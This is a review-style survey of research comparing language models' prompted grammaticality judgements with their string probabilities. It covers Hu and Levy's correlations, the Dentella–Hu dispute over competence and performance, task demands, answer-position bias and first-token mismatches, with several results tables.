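| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
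| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that the correlation generally weakens as the distance grows, either down the table or across it. The drop from word prediction to the grammar tasks is large, and so is the difference between word prediction and word comparison. The effect of the prompt is more limited. The simple question and the instruction give nearly the same values on every task, as expected from their identical endings. The complex question lowers the correlation by 0.16 for word prediction and 0.12 for word comparison, and has no visible effect on the two grammar tasks.

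Neither grammar task shows a decline across its row, and sentence comparison has a slightly higher correlation than sentence judgement, although it is supposedly the less direct of the two. These differences mean little, because a single correlation of 0.2 from 390 pairs has a standard error of about 0.05. So on grammar, the evidence is that the answers to all three prompts agree weakly with the probabilities, and there is no sign that rewording the prompt makes the agreement worse.

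Even in word prediction, the effect of the prompt depends on the text. On the news items, the average correlation fell from 0.85 with the simple question to 0.59 with the complex question, with a drop for all six models. On the factual statements, it fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and it rose for the two larger Flan-T5 models. This is possibly because the end of a factual statement is easy to work out from any prompt, whereas the last word of a news sentence depends more on the exact wording before it.

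### Individual models

The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives the correlation with the simple question, then the correlation with the complex question.

| Model | Word prediction | Word comparison | Sentence judgement | Sentence comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 small | 0.86 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.52 | 0.08 → 0.09 | −0.32 → −0.26 |
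| Flan-T5 large | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.21 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.44 |
| text-curie-001 | 0.95 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.06 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 0.00 → −0.20 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.90 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.87 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

The second number is lower in only 12 of the 24 cells, so less direct wording did not always weaken agreement. It is lower in nine of the 12 cells for the word tasks and three of the 12 for the grammar tasks. On word comparison, both davinci models' answers matched their own probabilities better with the complex question. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) later reused the three kinds of prompt to test implied meaning and found no stable order among them.

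One model, text-curie-001, accounts for much of the average effect of the prompt. Its correlation on word prediction drops from 0.95 to 0.43. Without this model, the average drop shrinks from 0.16 to 0.09 on word prediction and from 0.12 to 0.08 on word comparison.

Two outlying models pull down the average for sentence comparison. With the simple question, text-curie-001 has a correlation of zero and the smallest Flan-T5 has a correlation of −0.32, so its answers tended to run against its probabilities. The other four models have correlations between 0.41 and 0.45, and leaving out the two outliers raises the average from 0.23 to 0.43. The same four models average 0.47 on word comparison and 0.29 on sentence judgement. Their answers on sentence comparison, the task at the far end of Hu and Levy's ordering, therefore matched their probabilities almost as well as their answers on word comparison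 did, and clearly better than their answers on sentence judgement.

Leaving out two of six models after seeing the results is a weak basis for any new claim, and four models can't establish a different ordering. The results do show that the average for sentence comparison describes none of the models well. Part of the original pattern holds up better, since all six models have a lower correlation on sentence judgement than on word comparison with the simple question.

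Hu and Levy acknowledge that they tested only three types of prompt and a small class of models, and that worked examples in the prompt might bring the answers closer to the probabilities. They also warn that others may not be able to reproduce the OpenAI results, because the company controls access to the models.

### What changes when a prompt becomes less direct

The highest correlations come from prompts that a model can answer by doing what it does in the direct test. With the simple question for word prediction, the prompt ends with the same words as the direct test, "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and in both cases the model only has to continue the sentence. A model that ignored the question completely would give "wings" much the same probability both times, and its correlation would be close to 1.

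The OpenAI models fit this explanation. text-curie-001, which has the least training in following requests, has the highest correlation on the simple question, at 0.95, followed by text-davinci-002 at 0.90 and text-davinci-003 at 0.87. The complex question puts a question and the word "Answer:" after the opening, so the model can no longer just continue the sentence, and text-curie-001's correlation falls the most. The design of the simplest prompt therefore nearly guarantees high agreement, which makes that agreement poor evidence that a model can report its own predictions.

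The complex question differs from the simple one in wording as well as in the position of the tested text. For word prediction, the simple question is about the word "most likely" to come next, and the complex question is about the "best" next word. A model could reasonably answer the two differently, since the most predictable way to end a sentence need not be the best one. Some of the fall from 0.79 to 0.63 may come from the change in wording.

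The word comparison prompts also differ from the word prediction prompts in that they name both candidates. A language model often gives a higher probability to words it has just read, so mentioning "interview" can make it a more likely ending. The correlation for word comparison also uses the difference between two words' log probabilities instead of the log probability of one word. Some words are much easier to predict than others under any prompt, which raises the correlation for word prediction, but taking a difference removes whatever the two words have in common.

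In the grammar tasks, the answer is "Yes", "No", "1" or "2", and is no longer part of the tested text. All three prompts, even the simple question, ask for a particular answer after the sentence, so the model can't answer by continuing the sentence. That could explain why the complex question, which puts more words between the sentence and the answer, makes no difference to the average here. If so, agreement depends mainly on whether the model can continue the text or has to convert its knowledge into a label, and much less on the number of intervening words.

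The study can't confirm this, because the subject matter changes from facts and plausible events to grammar at the same point, and the direct score also changes from the probability of one word to that of a whole sentence. Ide and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support. Their template with the statement about grammar raised accuracy on BLiMP for all six models, by 0.4 to 6.4 points, so mentioning grammar did no harm as long as the measurement was still a string probability. When the text instead said that sentence A was acceptable and sentence B was not, and then gave both sentences, accuracy fell to between 58% and 72%, compared with 77% to 83% for the sentences alone. Ide and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with labels such as A and B. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't directly show what happens to agreement.

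A cleaner test would keep the sentences fixed and change one feature of the prompt at a time. A researcher could take the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" in four settings: after the opening alone, after a question that ends with the opening, after the opening followed by a question, and with the two words offered as options 1 and 2. Comparing the first two settings would show the effect of mentioning the task. Moving the question after the opening would show the effect of interrupting the sentence, and switching to numbered options would show the effect of the labels. Hu and Levy's first draft, *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, called for further work on which features of prompts cause the mismatch.

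## The dispute over what wrong grammaticality answers show

Hu and Levy compared models' answers with the same models' probabilities. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), also published in December 2023, compared models' answers with people's. The models did badly, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that they had not learned the relevant rules of English grammar. Hu and Levy, with three co-authors, replied that the test measured something other than knowledge of those rules. Much of the argument since then depends on a distinction that linguists made about people long before anyone applied it to language models.

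### Competence and performance

In 1965, Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a grammar, from performance, the speaker's use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue affect performance, so a mistake does not prove that the speaker lacks the rule.

The usual example is centre embedding, which places one clause inside another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Readers often fail to follow this at first but accept it after some thought. Many also make the opposite mistake and at first accept "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased died", in which the cat has no verb. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, note that tiredness, noise or a second task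 can make such sentences harder, as one would expect if people know the rule but run short of working memory.

Whether the same excuse is available to a language model is the main point in dispute.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

Dentella and colleagues used 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight grammatical phenomena. The phenomena include centre embedding, agreement attractors, the order of adverbs, and comparisons such as "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", which sounds fine but compares a number of couples with one person.

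They asked each model ten times about every sentence, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which Hu and Levy also tested, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. Each person judged the sentences for one phenomenon and saw each sentence ten times.

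The models were right 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Half the sentences were grammatical, so the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers together determine how each model did on the two kinds of sentence:

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
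| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

Dentella and colleagues call this pattern a yes-response bias. The model that accepted the most grammatical sentences also accepted the most ungrammatical ones, and no model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and much better on ungrammatical ones.

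Despite the bias, all three models accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, by 18 percentage points for text-davinci-002, 12 for text-davinci-003 and 14 for ChatGPT. A score that allows for the bias, like Hu and Levy's prompted scores, would reflect this difference. The difference is still small for programs that write nearly flawless English.

The models' answers to the same sentence also changed from one repetition to the next about one time in five, and on average 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the majority answer. People were more consistent on ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with practice, while the models did not.

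Part of this instability comes from how the programs choose their answers. With default settings they draw each token at random according to its probability, so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 will answer "No" about three times in ten. To check whether this randomness explained the errors, Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, so randomness did not explain the errors.

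Newer models still give unstable judgements. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ran each model three times at default settings and found a median accuracy gap of 0.22 between a model's best and worst runs in the same language. Sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.10. However, the benchmark's sentences were chosen because they tricked a panel of models, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary sentences.

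Dentella and colleagues also answered the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They first argued that a program issues a warning when it can't carry out a request, and they saw no warnings. This is unconvincing, because a model that misreads a question can still answer it fluently. They argued much more convincingly that if critics can reject any test that works for humans as unsuitable for models, no evidence could ever count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

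### Why more time might not help a model

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University and a co-author of Ziv's, had argued earlier in 2023 that a model's mistakes are always failures of competence. People who misread a centre-embedded sentence often get it right when they have more time, which shows that they knew the rule. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did in a sentence of this type. It answered that the sentence was nonsensical, and gave the same answer when he told it to think longer. He accepted that GPT-4 usually handled such sentences, but he attributed this to better competence, because he thought the model had no separate performance that could hide what it knew.

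Ziv and colleagues make the argument more generally. They see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change a model's behaviour on centre embedding or agreement. They also note that people can recognise a sentence as correct but unlikely, or as likely but incorrect. They say it is unclear whether models represent correctness separately from likelihood, though research into the models' internal workings might find that they do. In a lecture on language models, Katzir (2026) still presents the distinctions between competence and performance and between correctness and likelihood as the main architectural considerations.

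The point about time doesn't hold for all models. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes models that fail a problem when they answer at once but solve it when they first write out intermediate steps. It also describes an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". When Katzir told GPT-3.5 to think longer, it still gave its verdict straight away, so it didn't do this kind of extra computation.

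These examples show that extra time can help a model with reasoning and common sense, but not that it helps with grammar, where the evidence is more favourable to Katzir. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, December 2025) tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, at its highest effort setting. Even with that extra time, it accepted two sentences whose mistakes people notice when they have time to think: "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" and a centre-embedded sentence with a missing verb.

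This is a small test of one 2025 model, with three runs of each prompt and no statistical analysis, so it can't support a title about what ChatGPT represents in general. But it is the right kind of test of Katzir's argument, and a larger version on stronger models would be more useful than further examples from models that answer immediately.

### The same sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that forming good sentences doesn't require being able to describe the rules. The question put to the models also tests whether they know what "grammatically correct" means. So Hu and colleagues matched each of the 80 sentences with another to form a minimal pair, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences.

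The two davinci models now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people had also done poorly, with 47.1% of their judgements correct. The same models had scored close to chance when asked about the sentences one at a time. Hu and Levy had found this mismatch on other test items.

The models' probabilities also predicted people's judgments. For each sentence, Hu and colleagues subtracted its partner's surprisal from its own and correlated the difference with the share of people who accepted the sentence. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, meaning that people accepted a sentence more often when its surprisal was lower relative to its partner's. Grammatical sentences tended to have both lower surprisal and higher acceptance than ungrammatical ones, which probably explains some of the correlation. It therefore doesn't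 show how well the probabilities predict finer differences within either group.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. They found a pattern in people's errors, which Dentella and colleagues had attributed to fatigue, distraction and natural variation between speakers. On the pronoun sentences, one group of participants gave the expected answers, and another accepted every sentence, including the supposedly ungrammatical ones. Those used "themselves" for a single person, which is normal English for many speakers. Also, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had labelled ungrammatical. If speakers differ, a model that accepts such a sentence has not necessarily made a mistake.

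People had to press C for correct or N for incorrect, while the models could reply freely and researchers interpreted their replies. Finally, Hu and colleagues removed this difference by giving four models the instructions that people had seen, including the request to answer C or N. The yes-bias disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels better than people did.

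This last result deserves more attention than the minimal pairs because it meets the demand that models take the same test as people. It is also evidence that the yes-bias doesn't explain every wrong answer, since text-davinci-003 lost its bias and still did badly.

### Absolute and relative judgements

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu and colleagues had changed the test. People had judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two. More than half of the sentences were also new, since nearly every original sentence had to be paired with another.

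They then tried to use the probabilities to judge single sentences, as people do. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, there should be a threshold above which sentences are ungrammatical. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, which was about as accurate as the prompted answers.

A threshold on total surprisal was unlikely to work, because total surprisal grows with sentence length. One grammatical sentence in the test has 26 words, while the ungrammatical "Gary still perhaps drives to work" has six. Almost any threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second. The failure therefore doesn't show that the models are insensitive to the difference between the sentences in a pair.

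Still, the objection has merit. People can say that a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version, so their judgments must already discount length and rare words. In a minimal-pair comparison, the model doesn't have to do this, because a researcher has chosen two sentences with nearly the same words. Ziv and colleagues use this standard themselves but call it "extremely lenient", since a tiny preference for the grammatical sentence counts as success.

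Leivada and colleagues also complained that Hu and colleagues, who had no probabilities from people, compared human judgements with model probabilities, although Hu and Levy had warned against treating the two kinds of measurement as interchangeable. This complaint is only partly fair. A correlation between two different measures can show that one predicts the other, but it can't show that a model would pass the human test. Their other complaint, which is fair, was that in the test with the human instructions, Hu and colleagues counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ends in C.

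A test with identical wording can also be unequal if either people or models have had more preparation. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people did better than models on agreement in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

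### Later evidence from both camps

The sceptics repeated their experiment with larger models. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) tested Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on the four phenomena that had caused the most trouble, and compared them with the data on people from the first study. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. The model accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which means it rejected about 67% of the ungrammatical ones. People rejected more, but the model was still clearly better than chance, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that it did not have the yes-bias.

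ChatGPT-4 was less stable than people: 12.5% of its answers differed from the previous one, compared with 9.6% of theirs. Dentella and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not encoded the relevant rules. But when they kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people. They also warn that the model may have seen the test sentences in training, because the first study's materials were already online.

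By 2025 the sceptics had themselves confirmed the most important result, that a newer model could judge single sentences about as accurately as people. The dispute over how Hu and colleagues coded the answers therefore matters less. The model still differed from people in how stable its answers were and in the kind of mistakes it made.

*Language in vivo vs. in silico* also rejects the probability method more firmly than before. It argues that a probability is a number that humans interpret as a sign of grammaticality, so a model that assigns a sentence a low probability has not recognised the sentence as wrong. The paper also describes as paradoxical that the other camp calls models human-like because their probabilities agree with human judgements, yet rejects the tests that work for humans as unsuitable.

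Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) take the other side in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. They asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that Dentella and co-authors had used in 2024 to illustrate models' errors, on a scale from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (fully grammatical). They also had GPT-4o rate new sentences of the same types on the same scale, once with the ordinary instructions and once with a request for the ratings professional linguists would give.

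| Sentence | Label | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, as linguists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | grammatical | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | grammatical | 2.19 | 3 | 7 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria. | ungrammatical | 3.76 | 2 | 2 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
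| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | ungrammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

Goldberg and colleagues report that people disagreed with the labels on six of the seven sentences and agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five. Those counts treat a rating of 3.76 as acceptance, although the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4. Treating it as rejection lowers the counts to five and four, which weakens the result only slightly.

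The last two rows show why we can't tell what people know just by checking their answers against the labels. People rejected the sentence with the missing verb, which matches the label, but they rated the complete, grammatical sentence even lower. They probably gave the "correct" answer because they found both sentences unreadable. GPT-4o accepted the sentence type with the missing verb, and its rating rose to 7 when it was told to answer as a linguist. So it could change its standard on request, and its answers then matched the labels in five of the seven cases, but it still missed the same two illusions that o3-mini missed in the test by Murphy and colleagues.

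Results for other constructions are also mixed. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) asked models to rate sentences with a structure that Katzir had used against ChatGPT. English allows "the book that Anna bought and Ben read" but not "the book that Anna bought and Ben read the paper", because a gap in one half requires a gap in the other. GPT-4 got 83% of the English sets right and 29% of the Norwegian ones. It scored 100% on two other English constructions, so the results don't support a general claim that models can or can't judge grammar.

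### Whether judging is part of knowing

Researchers on both sides accept that the early models answered grammaticality questions badly and that the same models usually gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. They disagree about where to look for a model's competence. Katzir holds that behaviour reflects competence directly. Hu and colleagues look for competence in the string probabilities and treat an answer to a question as performance, which limits in other skills can impair. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) groups answers and string probabilities together as one kind of measure and contrasts them with what researchers can read from a model's internal activations. Dentella and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the competence of models was still "a gray zone".

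The dispute stems from a disagreement about whether knowing a rule includes recognising violations of it. The sceptics think it does. An English speaker who has learned the past tense of "eat" says "ate" and also notices that "eated" is wrong, and they think someone who only said "ate" would not have the rule in the human sense. The other camp thinks judging sentences is an additional skill, and that a system could be sensitive to sentence structure without it.

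Dentella and colleagues' own account of human testing gives some support to the second view. They note that speakers with little formal education in their language may find it hard to reflect on that language, so linguists often tell participants to judge by how they speak, not by what counts as correct. Researchers already adjust the task, then, so that a lack of practice in judging doesn't hide what a person knows. The sceptics can reply that people give reliable judgements with these instructions, and that early models didn't do so even when given the same ones.

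Millière and Rathkopf count a task requirement as an extra demand if it lowers a system's results and is separate from the ability that researchers want to measure. They think asking for a judgement meets both conditions when that ability is tracking grammaticality. They also propose treating a failure as evidence about competence if its cause lies in the parts of the model that handle grammar successfully, and as evidence about the task if its cause lies in parts that play no role in that success.

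The sceptics can accept this test and still object to the definition, because they want to measure human-like knowledge of language, which in their view includes judging whether sentences are grammatical. A model could therefore track grammaticality and still be a poor model of a human speaker. The evidence supports both conclusions for the davinci models. GPT-4's overall accuracy was as good as people's, so the case that it is a poor model of a human speaker rests on its less stable answers and its weakness with ungrammatical sentences.

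## Task difficulty, model size and answer format as causes of disagreement

If asking a model about grammar adds a demand unrelated to grammar, that demand should lower a weak model's accuracy more than a strong one's, so the accuracy gap between probabilities and answers should shrink as models grow. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found this trend, though it was barely statistically significant for grammar. Other studies traced part of the gap to the answer format, for example because a model prefers one letter over another. Nearly all of these studies measure accuracy rather than whether a model's answers and probabilities agree on each item.

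### Task demands

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it measures. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, but they can't yet talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the same sums into word problems changes its demands. For a language model, the demands of a prompt about grammar plausibly include interpreting the question, keeping two sentences distinct and expressing a preference as a number.

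Their prediction could have failed, because a weak model might do equally badly on every kind of test. They tested it on 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The grammar items were 650 BLiMP pairs, 50 from each of 13 categories, plus the minimal pairs that Hu and colleagues had built from Dentella and colleagues' sentences. The direct method compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. The prompt asked which sentence was "more grammatically correct in English" and requested a 1 or a 2. Each pair appeared in both orders, and accuracy was averaged over the two.

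They also tested word prediction on LAMBADA, a set of short passages whose last word is predictable only from the whole passage. They put "Prediction:" after each passage, much as Hu and Levy ended their complex question with "Answer:".

Hu and Frank measured the grammar gap in log odds. For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the gap between them is log 4 − log 1.5, or 0.98. They plotted the gaps but did not tabulate them. They found that the effect of the method depended on model size for word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, for grammar (p = 0.046).

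Seven of the 13 models belong to the Pythia and OLMo families, and in these the grammar gap hardly changed with size. Their prompted accuracy was close to 50% throughout, so the gap depended only on how accurate their probabilities were. Mistral contributed only one model, so the evidence that the grammar gap closes as models grow comes mostly from only two Gemma and three Llama 2 models. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia behaved differently because it was trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. That can't fully explain the pattern, since OLMo was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, as much as Llama 2 or more.

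Training time gave a clearer result for word prediction. Across ten stages in the training of OLMo 7B, the direct measure rose early and levelled off, while the prompted measure kept rising. Hu and Frank didn't repeat the comparison with the grammar items, because even the finished OLMo 7B did poorly on those prompts.

### Answer position

None of these 13 models had instruction training, which matters a great deal. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested eight base and eleven instruction-tuned models on their Ukrainian pairs. Ten of the 19 had an order consistency below 0.05, so they almost always named the same letter. These ten include seven of the eight base models, and the other base model scored only 0.19. All four models above 0.6 are instruction-tuned.

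Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, not size, separates the usable models from the rest. Their figures support the first half of this better than the second:

| Instruction-tuned model | Parameters | Accuracy, probabilities | Accuracy, prompt | Order consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 69.8% | 65.9% | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 76.6% | 73.1% | 0.67 |
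| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 57.8% | 52.6% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 64.0% | 60.5% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 73.6% | 73.8% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 61.2% | 60.9% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 64.0% | 69.5% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 65.1% | 67.0% | 0.66 |

Among the instruction-tuned models, consistency rises with size in every family. The five with at least 4 billion parameters, including two adapted to Ukrainian, score between 0.57 and 0.76, and the six smaller ones score at most 0.46. A model seems to need both instruction tuning and a certain size to be highly consistent. The claim that size doesn't help base models rests on two large models, one of which is a version of the other with extra training on Ukrainian text.

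Instruction tuning made models better at answering the grammaticality question but left their string probabilities slightly worse as a guide to grammar. Among the multilingual models, accuracy based on string probabilities averaged 70.2% for base versions and 67.2% for tuned versions, and it fell in five of the six cases where both versions of a model were available.

The table also provides a small test of Hu and Frank's prediction on newer, instruction-tuned models. In the Llama family, the accuracy gap falls from five points to zero as the models get larger. In Gemma it barely changes, and Qwen2.5 has no gap even in its smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That model is right about 61% of the time by either method, but it gives the same letter as its answer on almost every pair, so its prompted accuracy depends entirely on averaging the two orders.

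Label preferences also change with the language. Ide and colleagues placed the correct sentence under A about half the time, but the models they tested chose A between 36% and 73% of the time. The base version of Llama 3 chose A 55% of the time in English and 70.5% in Chinese.

### When the standard form is the less probable one

So far the answers have looked like the faulty measurement, but for one group of Ukrainian pairs the probabilities look faulty instead. Standard Ukrainian requires the vocative when addressing someone by name, so "Olezhe, zaidy" ("Oleh, come in") is correct and "Oleh, zaidy", with the ordinary form of the name, is not. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that string probabilities favoured the standard form in only 15.3% of the 300 vocative pairs, averaged over 19 models, compared with 95.1% for subject–verb agreement, a control. For the 16 models without Ukrainian adaptation,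 the vocative figure was 7.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models strongly preferred the wrong form.

Length explains only some of this, because scoring per token raises the average to just 32.3%. The main cause is probably the models' training data. Further training on Ukrainian text raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 26.7% to 56.0% on the vocative, while its accuracy on the control stayed at 100%. Training data could also explain the failures on phrases copied from Russian, which were mostly on a few items where Ukrainians commonly use the non-standard wording.

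The prompts were right in 32.5% of the vocative pairs, about 17 points more often than summed probabilities, but 8 to 12 points less often on each of the other five groups. The prompt asked which sentence follows the norms of standard Ukrainian, whereas a string's probability reflects how people write. If many people write "Oleh" instead of the vocative form, a well-informed model should give different results on the two tests.

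Lapa, an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters adapted to Ukrainian, was right on 98.6% of all pairs when prompted. It made 20 errors in total, so its answers were correct on at least 280 of the 300 vocative pairs, or 93%. Its probabilities were correct on 58% of those pairs. The length of the vocative forms may account for part of that difference, and Lapa's order consistency was only 0.57. Even so, when its answers and probabilities conflict on the vocative, the answers are usually correct.

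### The first token and the written answer

A chat model may open with "Sure!" and name its choice later, so a prompted score taken from the start of the reply can differ from what the model later writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two differ. They asked six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They also let each model write its reply and trained a classifier to identify the option it chose.

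On 414 opinion-survey questions, the answer indicated by the first token differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rates were 51.4% and 13.2%, and those for three Mistral models were between 9% and 15%. Reading the first token also understated the weaker models' accuracy. For example, Llama 2 7B got 34.9% of the exam questions right by its first token and 41.0% by its written answers.

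Many mismatches on the survey questions were refusals to give an opinion. Models are unlikely to refuse questions about grammar, so grammar prompts should produce fewer mismatches. Refusals don't explain every mismatch, though, and telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the problem in most cases without removing it. A formatting example could make it worse. When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter.

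In a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options of exam questions and measured how much each model's choice varied, in bits of entropy (zero if the choice never changes). The first-token choice had higher entropy than the written answer for Llama 2 7B (1.04 against 0.68) and Gemma 7B (0.87 against 0.56). Only Mistral 7B, which usually started its answer with the letter, had the same entropy for both, 0.52. Gemma tended to begin by repeating "Answer:", and reading the letter's probability two tokens later helped only a little.

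Some of the position preference in the Ukrainian study may come from reading only the first token, at least for its instruction-tuned models. Babarytskyi and colleagues say they did not test free-form answers. Ending the prompt with "My answer is", as Song and colleagues do, should reduce the mismatch between the first token and the full answer, but Wang and colleagues did not try it. Small differences between prompts can change how they compare with probabilities. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, two forced-choice prompts differed in their instructions and in whether the reply started with "My answer is". For two of the larger Gemma 4 models, only one of these prompts beat the probabilities by a wide margin.

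### Yes/no questions, templates and wording

Ide and colleagues compared nine scoring methods: three ways of scoring the bare sentence, the same three applied to a sentence inside a template, a template containing both sentences, and forced-choice and yes/no prompts. Two of the nine did better than the summed probability of the bare sentence: the summed probability of the sentence with its template, and the yes/no prompt. These are the accuracies for the four models that they tested in both languages:

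| Model | English: sentence | English: template | English: yes/no | Chinese: sentence | Chinese: template | Chinese: yes/no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 73.6 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 83.9 |

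Yes/no prompts are less dependable than the template, which helped every model. Yes/no prompts beat the plain sentence probability for five of six models in English, but for only one of six in Chinese. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the prompt is 12 points ahead of the probabilities in English and 3.5 points behind in Chinese. Since the model is the same size in both languages, size alone can't determine which method does better.

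The two better methods also succeed on different constructions. For most models, yes/no prompts did better on subject–verb agreement and on binding, the rules for what pronouns like "him" and "himself" can refer to. The template did better on ellipsis and on quantifiers such as "fewer than six". Ide and colleagues suspected that differences in sentence length caused this, but the data didn't support that explanation.

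They then combined the methods by majority vote, with five votes from different wordings. For the base version of Qwen2, three yes/no votes and two template votes reached 90.2% in English, while five yes/no votes reached 89.5% and five template votes 84.3%. In Chinese, the best mixture reached 90.5%, compared with 87.6% for yes/no votes alone and 88.4% for template votes alone. Combining the methods can only help if they make some of their mistakes on different pairs, so the gains are indirect evidence of item-by-item disagreement, though the English gain is under one point.

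Some pairs were hard for both methods. When the ungrammatical sentence had the same words as the grammatical one in a different order, as in "What did Rose hate reports and James find?", models' average accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 87.9% on other pairs. The gap was smaller for people, who scored 83.1% on the reordered pairs and 89.7% on the others. Such shared difficulty can raise the correlation between a model's direct and prompted scores.

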